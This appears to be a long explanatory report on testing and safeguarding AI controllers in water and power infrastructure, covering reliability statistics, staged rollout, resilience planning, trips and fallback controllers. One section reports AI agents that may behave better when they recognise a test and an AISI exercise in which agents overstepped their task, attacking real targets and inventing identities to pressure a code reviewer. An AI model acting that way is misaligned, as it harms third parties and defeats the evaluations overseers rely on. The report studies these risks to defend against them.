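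If the controller fails once during testing, the number of trials required rises from 30,000 to about 47,000, assuming the engineers leave the fault in place. If they fix it, they have a new controller and, strictly speaking, should restart the trials.

The figures in the table are a good reason to test the protective layers separately. Technicians could test the trip against 300 realistic overdoses on a rig in a few weeks, whereas nobody can run a waterworks for 3,000 years to check its accident rate. If the layers fail independently, multiplying their separate results supports a claim about the whole plant that no direct test could.

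The controller itself is harder to test. K-water's 43 plants could together collect three years of shadow running in 26 days, but only if they all used the same model on similar water. The trials also have to be independent, but in a dry week a dosing controller makes nearly the same decision every time. *Physical AI* gives a similar warning about robot trials that share a setup or an operator.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit by a different method. They imagined an assessor who starts with no opinion about the software and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The assessor should then put the chance of another t clean hours at

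t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so an assessor would need to see a billion hours without failure just to expect a 50% chance of a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults helps less as testing continues, because the frequent faults turn up first and the rare ones remain. In one military-style command system, Littlewood and Strigini found that about 12 times as much testing gave less than four times the average running time between failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take at least 45,000 years for each of six experimental programs at NASA. They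 also considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. This exception matters a great deal for water systems. A dosing controller that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If a simulator takes a tenth of a second for each decision, it can run through three years of them in less than nine hours. Simulating three thousand years would take one computer about a year, or a hundred computers less than four days.

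But the result then depends on the simulator. Looking back two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but said doubts about the test equipment then matter more. The utility has to trust that the simulated storms resemble real ones and that the program marking the answers uses the right dose. If there is a 5 percent chance that the simulator gets storms badly wrong, running it for another thousand simulated years doesn't reduce that chance.

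Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The reliability an assessor can claim depends on the system and the evidence. Similarly, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

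### Ways around the limit

The most common reply is that assessors already know who built the system, how simple it is and what similar systems have done. It is hard to turn this knowledge into a number without wishful thinking. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains a cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses the most pessimistic complete set of beliefs that fits this statement. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extends the method to the worst-case chance that software will run without failure in future.

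Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that an assessor needs a certain amount of confidence before operational testing begins. Without it, even a favourable record eventually lowers confidence. This is because their method allows for tests that depend on one another, so a very long record without failures may only mean that the tests kept repeating one easy case. Records from live operation can also leave an assessor unable to tell which kinds of failure occurred. In that case, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends assuming the least favourable possibility.

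A vendor's good track record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a development method has met its target on all ten previous projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11/12 chance of success on the eleventh, assuming no other prior knowledge. The remaining one-in-twelve chance of missing the target leaves little assurance when the target is one failure in a million hours. Prior evidence can still make an otherwise impractical test practical when the target is modest. Modest targets are probably appropriate for most infrastructure AI, since other protections back it up.

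Formal verification avoids sampling by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. That makes it too pessimistic now to hold, as Littlewood and Strigini did in 1993, that no real problem is small and well understood enough for such a proof to give practically complete assurance. The dosing plant's limiter is much simpler than a kernel, and an engineer could prove that it never lets through more than 4 milligrams per litre, but only if the flow meter reads correctly. An engineer couldn't prove that the AI always picks the right dose, because the right dose has no exact definition.

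The third option is to aim the tests at rare conditions, which is the best use of a simulator. Suppose a severe storm reaches the plant on one day in 1,000, and the utility wants to show that storms cause a dangerous command on fewer than one day in a million. With randomly chosen days it would need about three million. It could instead simulate 3,000 different storms. If the controller handles them all, its failure rate in a storm is below one in 1,000, and

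1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Targeting storms in testing reduces the amount of testing needed by a factor of a thousand. The calculation requires a reliable figure for how often storms occur, and performance on ordinary days needs separate evidence. More seriously, engineers can only target conditions they have thought of. Shadow running on live data is slower but may reveal conditions they haven't considered.

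### Retraining and changed conditions

Any change to the model or the plant weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to how much worse a faulty repair can make software, so engineers must run the new version for a long time before they can be confident in the repair. The same applies to retraining, which can change every parameter in the model.

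A plant that retrains its controller every three months can observe each version for at most three months. Even if nothing goes wrong in that time, the live record shows only that the version makes fewer than 3 ÷ 0.25, or 12, dangerous commands a year. The plant in the invented example needs evidence that the rate is below one a year. Engineers can carry over some confidence from earlier versions by checking that each new one still passes the old test cases, but passing them doesn't rule out new problems.

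Evidence of a model's reliability also goes out of date if the model is left unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and the environment at a treatment works changes. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation* lists growth of the bacterial film that cleans the sewage, planned maintenance and the seasons as causes of drift, and states that its model is expected to need regular retraining or adaptation. A utility must therefore choose between an old model with a long record on water that has since changed and a new model with hardly any record. The sensible compromise is probably to retrain only when monitoring shows a real loss of accuracy, and to repeat the simulated storms and a period of shadow running each time.

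### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty update to ordinary software can cause widespread and expensive disruption. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

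According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis of August 2024, the file contained detection rules of a type with 21 fields, but the part of Falcon that read them received only 20 values to compare. Earlier rules accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never looked for the missing one. A rule in the July file required a specific value there, which made Falcon read past the end of its list. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole machine.

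Several checks had missed this. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule in March, but with a test rule that accepted anything in the 21st field. Later rules had worked on customers' machines because they also accepted anything there. An automatic validator inspected the July file, but it was built on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. None of these results came from running a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike relied on them and released the file without first trying it on a small group of customers.

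Staged release would almost certainly have caught the fault. The file crashed machines soon after they loaded it, so releasing it to 1,000 computers first and waiting an hour or two would have been enough. About 1,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A fault that hits one machine in 10,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of going undetected in the same check, but it would then crash only about 850 of the 8.5 million.

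A staged rollout may not limit the harm from a faulty AI model in a water system. A dosing model that fails only in storms would pass any first stage held in a dry month. A storm would later reach every plant in the region on the same day, and the model would fail at all of them together.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. A plant should therefore check that it can restore the old controller when the new one has stopped responding.

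CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files and given customers more control over when they arrive. The delay is a risk for a security product, since an attacker can use the hours before the last machines get the update. Waiting is much less risky for a dosing model, which seldom needs an update the same day. The faulty file went through lighter checks because it was data rather than a new version of the program. This matters to utilities because a retrained model is also a data file.

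### Agents that may recognise a test

All the statistics above hold only if a system behaves the same way in a test as in operation. A regression model that takes in six numbers can't tell the two apart, but a language-model agent might, because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests. An oddly tidy network or an invented company name can reveal a test. If the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, 30,000 clean trials put a limit on its failure rate in tests but provide very little evidence about its failure rate at the plant, and running more of the same trials doesn't help.

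There is some evidence that tests can fail to predict how a model will behave in real use. AISI tested whether Claude models would undermine safety research and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic, which makes the models, acknowledges that it is hard to build evaluations that predict real behaviour, and the evaluation group METR raised related doubts when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

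Testing an agent can also cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

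AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against misuse, so the numbers don't show how often this would happen in normal use. Some of the task instructions also wrongly implied that the exercise could not be solved legitimately. The activity ran from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI then stopped everything within an hour. In its report, AISI said it was not yet certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the software project.

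AISI is now adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. A utility testing an agent that can operate pumps would need the same precautions, and a test rig with no connection to the real pumps. Shadow mode also needs a physical barrier. If only a software setting keeps the agent's commands out of the plant, an error in that setting turns a shadow test into live operation. Sending readings to the agent through a data diode, which passes data in only one direction, would prevent this.

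## The case for resilience: keeping the service running when AI fails

Engineers can test only for conditions they have thought of, so some failures will reach a working plant however good the tests were. For example, Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that in November 2026 IT teams were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and that some of their patches caused system failures. A utility's list of AI risks might include a wrong dose and a hacked model, but probably not an outage caused by fixing a flaw. Resilience engineers assume that every such list is incomplete, so they plan for how the service will continue, and how fast it will recover, when something unexpected goes wrong.

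### Four abilities and graceful extensibility

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel defines resilience as a system's ability to adjust how it works before, during and after a disturbance so that it can keep doing what people need. The system includes staff and procedures as well as machines. *Epilogue*, a chapter on Hollnagel's method for assessing organisations, divides resilience into the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate.

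When a large generator stops, grid operators respond by starting a reserve one. Waterworks staff monitor an AI's chlorine doses by comparing them with samples they test by hand. Hollnagel (2020) also counts watching events outside the organisation as monitoring, which for a waterworks could mean algae upstream or a security warning from a supplier.

British plans illustrate the other two abilities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government is studying how to identify and report near misses involving AI, so that others can learn from them quickly. It is also trying to anticipate a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Neither plan has produced detailed rules yet.

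Hollnagel (2010) holds that an organisation lacking any one of the four abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at the others. For example, being able to switch to manual dosing within ten minutes helps little if nobody notices for a day that the AI is wrong. Hollnagel also rejects counting accidents as a measure of resilience. If a plant has never lost its AI, its clean record does not show that its staff could cope without it.

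David Woods studies what happens when trouble goes beyond anything a system was built to handle. A brittle system collapses suddenly at that point. Woods's *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018) describes the opposite quality, which lets a system stretch. Suppose a grid has enough reserve to survive the loss of its largest generator, and then loses two. A brittle grid would black out the whole region. In a grid that can stretch, operators ask factories to shut down, cut off districts in turn for an hour each and keep the hospitals running. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that people facing a completely new failure have to work out what to do on the spot and change the system themselves.

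AI can make a plant less resilient if it replaces the people who used to improvise. Teams of four run Korea's Hwaseong waterworks, which is probably plenty on a normal day but leaves few people to spare if the automatic dosing fails in a storm.

### Preparing the dosing plant

Many practical measures come from the power industry. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the US electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, recommends several that would also suit the invented dosing plant.

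Spare capacity and stored supplies give the staff time. The plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour, so if it stops, a full tank of 6,000 cubic metres of treated water can supply customers for six hours, or for 15 hours at the night flow of 400 cubic metres an hour. With a spare pump and a spare controller already loaded with its program, the staff don't have to wait for a delivery. The plant uses 48 kilograms of chlorine a day at its normal dose of 2 milligrams per litre, so 1,440 kilograms would last 30 days. Operators working without the AI might raise the dose to 3 milligrams per litre as a precaution, and the stock would then last 20 days.

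For manual operation, the plant needs a pump that staff can set by hand even when the network is down, a test kit, and a printed table of doses for different flows and types of water. It also needs operators who still have the skill to set doses by hand and can take over in time.

Engineers can also divide a network into parts that can run alone, called islands. A microgrid, for instance, is a small area with its own generators that can disconnect from the main grid and keep supplying power. The dosing plant could have two treatment lines, each with its own pump, sensor and controller, so that a fault in one would still leave half the output. But if both lines use the same AI model, an unusual storm could make both fail together. Running one of them on a conventional controller would be safer.

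A black start is a restart without outside power. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can generate any, so grids rely on a few stations that can start by themselves and then power up the rest. A waterworks needs a diesel generator for the same purpose. E-ISAC and SANS apply the idea to computers too. In what they call a "cyber blackstart", staff rebuild a system from bare hardware using stored configurations. The dosing plant would keep offline copies of its control programs and dose limits, because without them it could have power and chlorine but no working controllers. Each copy would have a digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has altered the file.

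Drills show whether the rest of the plan works. Once a month, staff could switch off the AI for a shift, with the trip still active, and time how long they take to return to a correct dose. They might discover that the printed table is two years out of date. E-ISAC and SANS recommend practising different scenarios, because the next attacker may deliberately act differently from the last.

### Losing an AI supplier

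An AI supplier might have an outage, go out of business, withdraw a model or be ordered by a government to shut it down. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) notes that a US bill introduced in July would make developers restrict or switch off a model that could cause a catastrophe. A waterworks using such a model could lose it without having done anything wrong.

One supplier's failure can affect many utilities at once. In October 2026, a suspected cyber incident at CUSI, which handles bill payments for utilities, caused problems in several US states. Customers paid with cash or checks instead (Topping, 2026, *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments*). That fallback was workable because a late payment does little harm, but a water utility can't go several days without a working chlorine pump.

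The first step in a continuity plan is to find out which AI functions would stop. The dosing plant might have three:

| AI function | If the supplier cuts access | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing model running on site | It keeps working but gets no updates | The previous version, or a conventional controller |
| Demand forecast from a cloud service | It stops at once | Demand on similar days in past years |
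| Language-model assistant for alarms | It stops at once | The ordinary alarm list, then a second supplier |

If an update to a model goes wrong, the plant can return to an older version that it has already tested. But if both versions run on the supplier's computers, the plant loses both when those computers fail. The contract should therefore let the utility keep a copy on site and continue using it if the supplier closes. Ordinary backups restore the plant's data, but not a model that someone else was hosting.

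A second supplier protects against more kinds of failure but costs more to keep ready. The replacement may rank the same alarms differently, so staff have to test it before they need it and repeat the tests when either product changes. They should also check that the two suppliers don't use the same underlying model or data centre. *Why every enterprise needs an AI model exit strategy* (Padmanabhan, 2026) argues for planning a switch in advance. For a small waterworks, a conventional controller and a good alarm list are probably a better use of money than a second AI contract.

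### The resilience curve

Engineers measure how well a service came through a disruption by plotting its level over time, Q(t), with 1 as normal service and 0 as none. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces this resilience curve to work by Bruneau and colleagues in 2003. The lost service is the area between the curve and the normal level above it:

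lost service = ∫₀ᵀ (Q_normal(t) − Q(t)) dt

where T is the length of the period studied. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) interprets this area as "aggregate harm". It is smaller if the drop is shallow or the recovery is fast.

Suppose the AI at the dosing plant fails once a year. By hand, the staff can safely treat only 40 percent of the water that customers need, so service falls by 0.6. They take ten hours to get the old controller running, and output then climbs steadily back to normal over four hours. The climb forms a triangle on the graph, so its area is half its height times its length:

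0.6 × 10 + ½ × 0.6 × 4 = 7.2 hours of full service

After a year of drills, the staff can start the old controller in two hours instead of ten:

0.6 × 2 + ½ × 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 hours of full service

The AI still fails once a year, but customers lose only a third as much service as before. To get the same result only by preventing failures, the utility would have to cut the failure rate to one every three years. That could be much harder with a learned controller, and demonstrating it would take about nine years without a failure.

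The tank makes the difference larger. Suppose customers use a steady 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the tank is full when the AI fails. With the slow recovery, the shortfall of 600 cubic metres an hour empties the tank after ten hours, and customers go short by 1,200 cubic metres while output climbs. With the fast recovery, the tank covers the total shortfall of 2,400 cubic metres, so customers don't go short.

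Some engineers use a ratio instead. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) divides the area under the actual curve by the area under the normal one. Without the tank, the slow recovery scores 0.70 over a day and the fast one 0.90. Over a week, the scores are almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.99, so the ratio is useful only for comparing events over equal periods.

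The area also gives all lost service equal weight. An hour with no water counts the same as ten hours at 90 percent, although the full outage could be far worse for a hospital. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) also points out that a curve describes the outcome of one event. A plant that recovers quickly from a broken pump might still do badly when its AI supplier disappears, which is why Hollnagel assesses abilities instead of outcomes.

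### The attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015

The best-documented case of recovery by hand followed the attack on three Ukrainian power distribution companies on 23 December 2015, which cut off about 225,000 customers. The attackers took over the operators' control software, and staff at one company watched as the attackers moved their cursors and opened breakers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the number of substations affected at over 50. E-ISAC and SANS had counted at least 27 in 2016, but thought the true figure was higher.

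The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so control rooms couldn't close the breakers again. They wiped computers, switched off backup power supplies and flooded a call centre with calls. The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to work the equipment by hand, which restored power within six hours.

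The true loss was probably somewhat lower than 1.35 million customer-hours, a figure that assumes every customer lost power for six hours. Nobody has measured how long the outage would have lasted without manual switching. But the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely more than two months later, so manual switching almost certainly shortened the outage by days or more.

The case also shows that whether a system appears to have recovered depends on what its resilience curve measures. *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data* (2020) draws separate curves for failed components and for customers without power. In Ukraine, the customer curve returned to normal the same day, but a curve for remote control would have stayed low into late February. Until then, the companies were less able to deal with another attack.

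The systems that failed did not use AI, but the recovery would have worked in much the same way if they had. The engineers could close the breakers because the equipment still had hand controls and staff were available to operate them. It also helped that the attackers did little lasting damage to the grid itself. If they had destroyed large transformers, switching by hand could not have made up for the loss.

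### The halt to US flights in November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped every departing flight in the country for more than four hours. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda attributes this to a routine system change that caused a problem the safeguards neither detected nor contained. The day before, another routine change took down Microsoft's cloud office services worldwide for about a day. Roda notes that nobody has linked either failure to AI.

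Stopping departures was a safe response to a communications failure, because a plane on the ground can't collide with one in the air. But it cut service to zero, whereas the Ukrainian companies could restore theirs before repairing their computers. The disruption also lasted well beyond the halt, and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes waves of further travel problems. A halt leaves aircraft and crews in the wrong cities, so a resilience curve that ended when departures resumed would miss part of the loss.

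A waterworks can dose chlorine from a printed table, but an airport can't run air traffic control that way. In services like this, a separate backup system has to do most of what a manual fallback would do elsewhere. The backup also has to stay on the old software until the new version has proved reliable, or one faulty change could disable both systems.

### Whether resilience is neglected

The AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risks and should become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, making models behave well and limiting access to them will not prevent every misuse, so society also needs defences that still work after someone has misused a model.

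This argument is convincing for attacks on infrastructure. A water company has no say in how AI developers train their models, and an attacker may use an open model whose safeguards anyone can remove. But the company can make sure its pumps have hand controls, which work however capable the attacker's software is.

The claim about neglect is harder to judge because Kapoor and colleagues do not back it with a comparison of spending, and it concerns society as a whole. Utilities have prepared for storms and power cuts for decades, so they have hardly neglected general resilience, but they probably have neglected preparing for the loss of AI. Utility Dive reports that New York's regulator cited the risk of "growing dependency" when it ordered its audit of utilities' AI. Without knowing where utilities use AI, a regulator can't tell whether they have fallbacks for it.

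People who expect superintelligence soon would object that generators and drills won't protect against it, and that slowing AI down matters more. Kapoor and colleagues disagree because they think human institutions will limit how fast AI changes the world. A utility doesn't have to settle that dispute to prepare for outages, bad updates and ordinary intrusions, which already happen.

### Cost and irreversible harm

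The most common objection to resilience is that spare capacity is expensive and sits idle most of the time. Woods (2019) accepts that resources are always finite but argues that people can respond to surprise only if someone has invested in the means beforehand. The question is then how much spare capacity to buy.

At the dosing plant, faster recovery saves 4.8 hours of full service per failure. If an hour without water costs the town $50,000 and the AI fails once a year, that is worth $240,000 a year. This would easily justify drills and upkeep of the old controller, which might cost $60,000 a year, but not a complete second treatment works at $2 million a year. If the AI failed only once in 20 years, the saving would drop to $12,000 a year, and even the drills and upkeep would not be worth it for AI failures alone.

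A tank, a generator and a trained crew are also useful in a storm, a power cut or a cyberattack, so AI failures don't have to justify their whole cost. This is an advantage over measures that protect against only one cause. Neighbouring plants can share some spares, though a faulty model update could make them all need the same spare on the same day. Funding is a harder problem, because the town bears most of the cost of an outage while the utility pays for the tank. A utility left to itself will probably buy too little backup.

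The other objection, correctly, is that recovery can't undo deaths or permanent damage. If the AI overdoses the water and people drink it, restoring a normal dose an hour later doesn't help those who are already ill. The resilience curve doesn't show this harm, because it can return to 1 even after people have died. Counting lost hours makes sense for interruptions, but a utility has to count deaths and injuries separately.

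Some resilience measures do reduce this kind of harm. Suppose the AI orders ten times the normal dose, the limiter fails and half an hour passes before anyone stops the pump. In that time, 500 cubic metres of water at 20 milligrams per litre enter the 6,000-cubic-metre tank. If it mixes well with the 5,500 cubic metres already there at 2 milligrams, the result is

(5,500 × 2 + 500 × 20) / 6,000 = 3.5 milligrams per litre

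which is below the 4 milligrams that the limiter would have allowed. The tank has turned a dangerous dose into a high one and given the staff time to test the water before more of it leaves. But real tanks don't always mix well, and after two hours of the same overdose the concentration would be about 7 milligrams. The tank can only delay the harm, so something still has to stop the pump.

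## The case for automatic shutdown and fallback control in the plant

An automatic trip protects a plant without anyone having to work out what went wrong. At the dosing plant it responds to the chlorine in the pipe, so it stops the pump whether the cause is a modelling error, a cyberattack or a typing mistake. Refineries and chemical plants rely on such systems, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites them as the precedent for the AI kill switches that US politicians have recently proposed. Engineers who favour this approach would put a trip around any AI that controls dangerous equipment. Many would also add a fallback controller that takes over before the trip is needed, so the plant can keep running.

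### From sensor to valve

In a safety instrumented system, a sensor measures the process and a logic solver, which is a small dedicated computer or a set of relays, compares the reading with a limit. If the reading passes the limit, a final element, usually a valve or a switch, brings the process to its safe state. At the invented plant, the logic solver cuts the dosing pump's power if the chlorine sensor reads more than 5 milligrams per litre. Engineers normally choose a power switch that needs a constant current to stay closed, so a cut cable also stops the pump.

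IEC 61508 covers such equipment in all industries, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants. Under IEC 61508, each safety function deals with one specific hazardous event, so the trip for too much chlorine does not protect against too little. That requires a separate function, perhaps one that closes the outlet valve.

According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design first, protective devices such as a trip second, and information for users third. A pump too small to deliver a harmful dose would therefore be better than a trip. At this plant, though, a pump just big enough for the normal daytime dose could still deliver 5 milligrams per litre at the night flow.

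Both standards call for the safety system to be separate from ordinary control. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, says the purpose is to reduce common-cause, common-mode and systematic failures. If one computer both sets the dose and runs the trip, a crash that leaves the pump running too fast also disables the trip. The trip is then certain to fail, even if its calculated PFD is 0.01. IEC 61511 does allow a combined system if the whole of it meets the safety standard. Vendors sell combined systems, and the Association wrote its guidance to help buyers check that these keep the required separation.

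AI adds another reason for separation. A plant that retrains its dosing model every three months changes its ordinary control system each time, but if the trip shares nothing with the model, the evidence that the trip works remains valid. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also recommends using different technology, independent power and other utilities, and physical separation. Separation shown on a diagram can still fail in practice, as it did in 2017 when the TRITON attackers reached a Saudi plant's safety controllers.

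### Integrity levels and the test interval

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives each level's range for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), for functions needed at most once a year. The last column shows how rare undetected dangerous failures must be if technicians test the function yearly.

| Level | PFD | Average time between undetected dangerous failures |
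|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | More than 5 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | More than 50 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | More than 500 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | More than 5,000 years |

The last column follows from the rule for a sticking valve, which has a short derivation. Suppose a function fails dangerously, without anyone noticing, at a constant rate λ. The chance that it has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The average over a test interval of length T is

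PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT / 2

Only dangerous, undetected failures count towards λ. If the logic solver notices that it has lost the sensor's signal, technicians can repair the fault within hours. With two undetected dangerous failures per million hours and yearly tests,

PFD ≈ 0.000002 per hour × 8,760 hours / 2 ≈ 0.009

This barely meets SIL 2. Testing every six months would halve the figure to about 0.004, but testing every two years would double it to about 0.018, which is SIL 1.

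The failure rate covers the whole chain from sensor to switch. Suppose the sensor contributes 0.5 failures per million hours, the logic solver 0.1 and the power switch 1.4. Even a perfect logic solver would cut the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by only 5 percent, so it makes more sense to spend the money on the switch.

The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90 percent, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The PFD is then

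0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.09 ≈ 0.017

so an imperfect test is enough to move the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

An unreliable AI can change how the accident rate should be calculated. HSE uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for systems that rarely have to act and a failure rate per hour for those that act often or continuously. If the trip faces one dangerous dose every ten years and has a PFD of 0.009, there are about 0.1 × 0.009, or 0.0009, accidents a year. If a worse controller sends a dangerous dose every week, the first dose after the trip fails causes an accident. The accident rate is then about the same as the trip's own failure rate, 0.0175 a year or one accident in 57 years, which is about 20 times the rate with the better controller and the same trip.

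These numbers don't cover mistakes in design. If a programmer enters the limit as 50 milligrams instead of 5, the trip fails on most overdoses, however often technicians replace the switch. The standards call this a systematic failure, so a SIL also comes with rules on how engineers specify, write and check the software.

### Spurious trips

A spurious trip stops the plant when there is no hazard. Designers who make the power switch open when a cable breaks choose to accept more spurious trips in order to miss fewer overdoses.

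Engineers face the same choice when they decide how much evidence the trip needs. Say the chlorine sensor takes a reading every minute, and an air bubble makes one reading in 10,000 falsely high. If a single high reading stops the pump, the plant gets about 53 spurious trips a year. If the trip waits for two high readings in a row, the number falls to

525,600 readings × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.005 a year

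or one in 190 years. That assumes one false reading doesn't make the next more likely, which is optimistic because a bubble can stick to a sensor for several minutes.

Each extra reading delays a genuine trip by a minute, during which about 17 cubic metres of overdosed water pass the pump. With a 6,000-cubic-metre tank downstream, this plant can easily wait three or four minutes, whereas a breaker that protects a power line has a fraction of a second. Requiring two sensors to agree also reduces spurious trips, but one sensor stuck at a low reading can then block a genuine trip.

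Spurious trips are expensive, and they can also make the plant less safe. Staff who have restarted the pump every week for months will be tempted to bypass the trip. If they leave it off for 1 percent of the year, less than four days, its PFD roughly doubles:

0.99 × 0.009 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.019

An AI that saves money by running the plant closer to its limits will trigger more automatic shutdowns, so the designer should subtract the cost of those shutdowns from the savings. Shutting down must also be safe, which is not true of every process.

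### Handing over before the limit

In the Simplex architecture, a general approach also called runtime assurance, a fallback controller takes over while the plant is still within its limits. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, describe an advanced controller that may be unsafe, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Their central idea is the recoverable state, from which the fallback controller could take over and keep the plant safe from then on.

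Suppose the AI at the invented plant also decides how much water to treat, and treats less when electricity is expensive. Customers use 1,000 cubic metres an hour. The tank must always hold at least 1,000 cubic metres to give the chlorine time to work. The plant can cut its output at once, but it can raise its hourly output by only 300 cubic metres each hour, because a sudden rush of water would push dirt through the filters. The fallback controller raises output at that rate until it matches demand.

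If output is D cubic metres an hour below demand, the fallback needs D/300 hours to catch up. The shortfall shrinks steadily, so the tank loses ½ × D × D/300, or D²/600 cubic metres, in the meantime. A state is therefore recoverable if

tank level ≥ 1,000 + D²/600

At the moment the tank holds 2,000 cubic metres and the plant is treating 400 an hour. The price of electricity jumps, and the next decision goes as follows:

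1. The AI proposes cutting output to 100 cubic metres an hour.
2. The monitor predicts the state after the next five minutes. With a shortfall of 900 an hour, the tank would lose 75 cubic metres and hold 1,925.
3. The monitor checks whether that state is recoverable. It would need 1,000 + 900²/600, or 2,350 cubic metres, so it is not.
4. The monitor blocks the command, and the fallback starts raising output from 400. The tank falls to 1,400 cubic metres and then stops falling.

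If the AI had proposed staying at 400, the monitor would have let the command through, because the tank would have held 1,950 cubic metres after five minutes and needed only 1,600.

The monitor rejected a state with 1,925 cubic metres in the tank, which was still well within the limit. An ordinary alarm set at 1,000 would have sounded more than an hour later. By then the fallback would have needed another 1,350 cubic metres to catch up, so the tank would have run dry.

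Damare and colleagues generalise this check with a barrier certificate, a function of the plant's state. The function is negative in every unsafe state, and once it is positive the fallback keeps it positive. In the tank example, the level minus 1,000 minus D²/600 is a barrier certificate. While the fallback is catching up, the level and the reserve the fallback needs fall at the same speed, so the difference between them never shrinks. The decision module predicts the function's value one step ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error and hands control to the fallback if the result is zero or less. It also hands over control if the plant gets too close to the edge of the range in which that error estimate holds.

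The team applied this to a microgrid in an industry-standard simulator. A neural network controlled the voltage, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The design kept the voltage safe even when the team attacked the neural network.

The plant also needs a rule for returning control to the AI, or the two controllers could swap every few minutes. Damare and colleagues return control only when another switch looks unlikely for several steps. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the fallback stays in control permanently. Their version retrains the AI while the fallback runs the plant, then returns control to the AI. For a waterworks, it is probably wiser to have an engineer review the rejected command before the AI resumes control, since a retrained model needs new tests.

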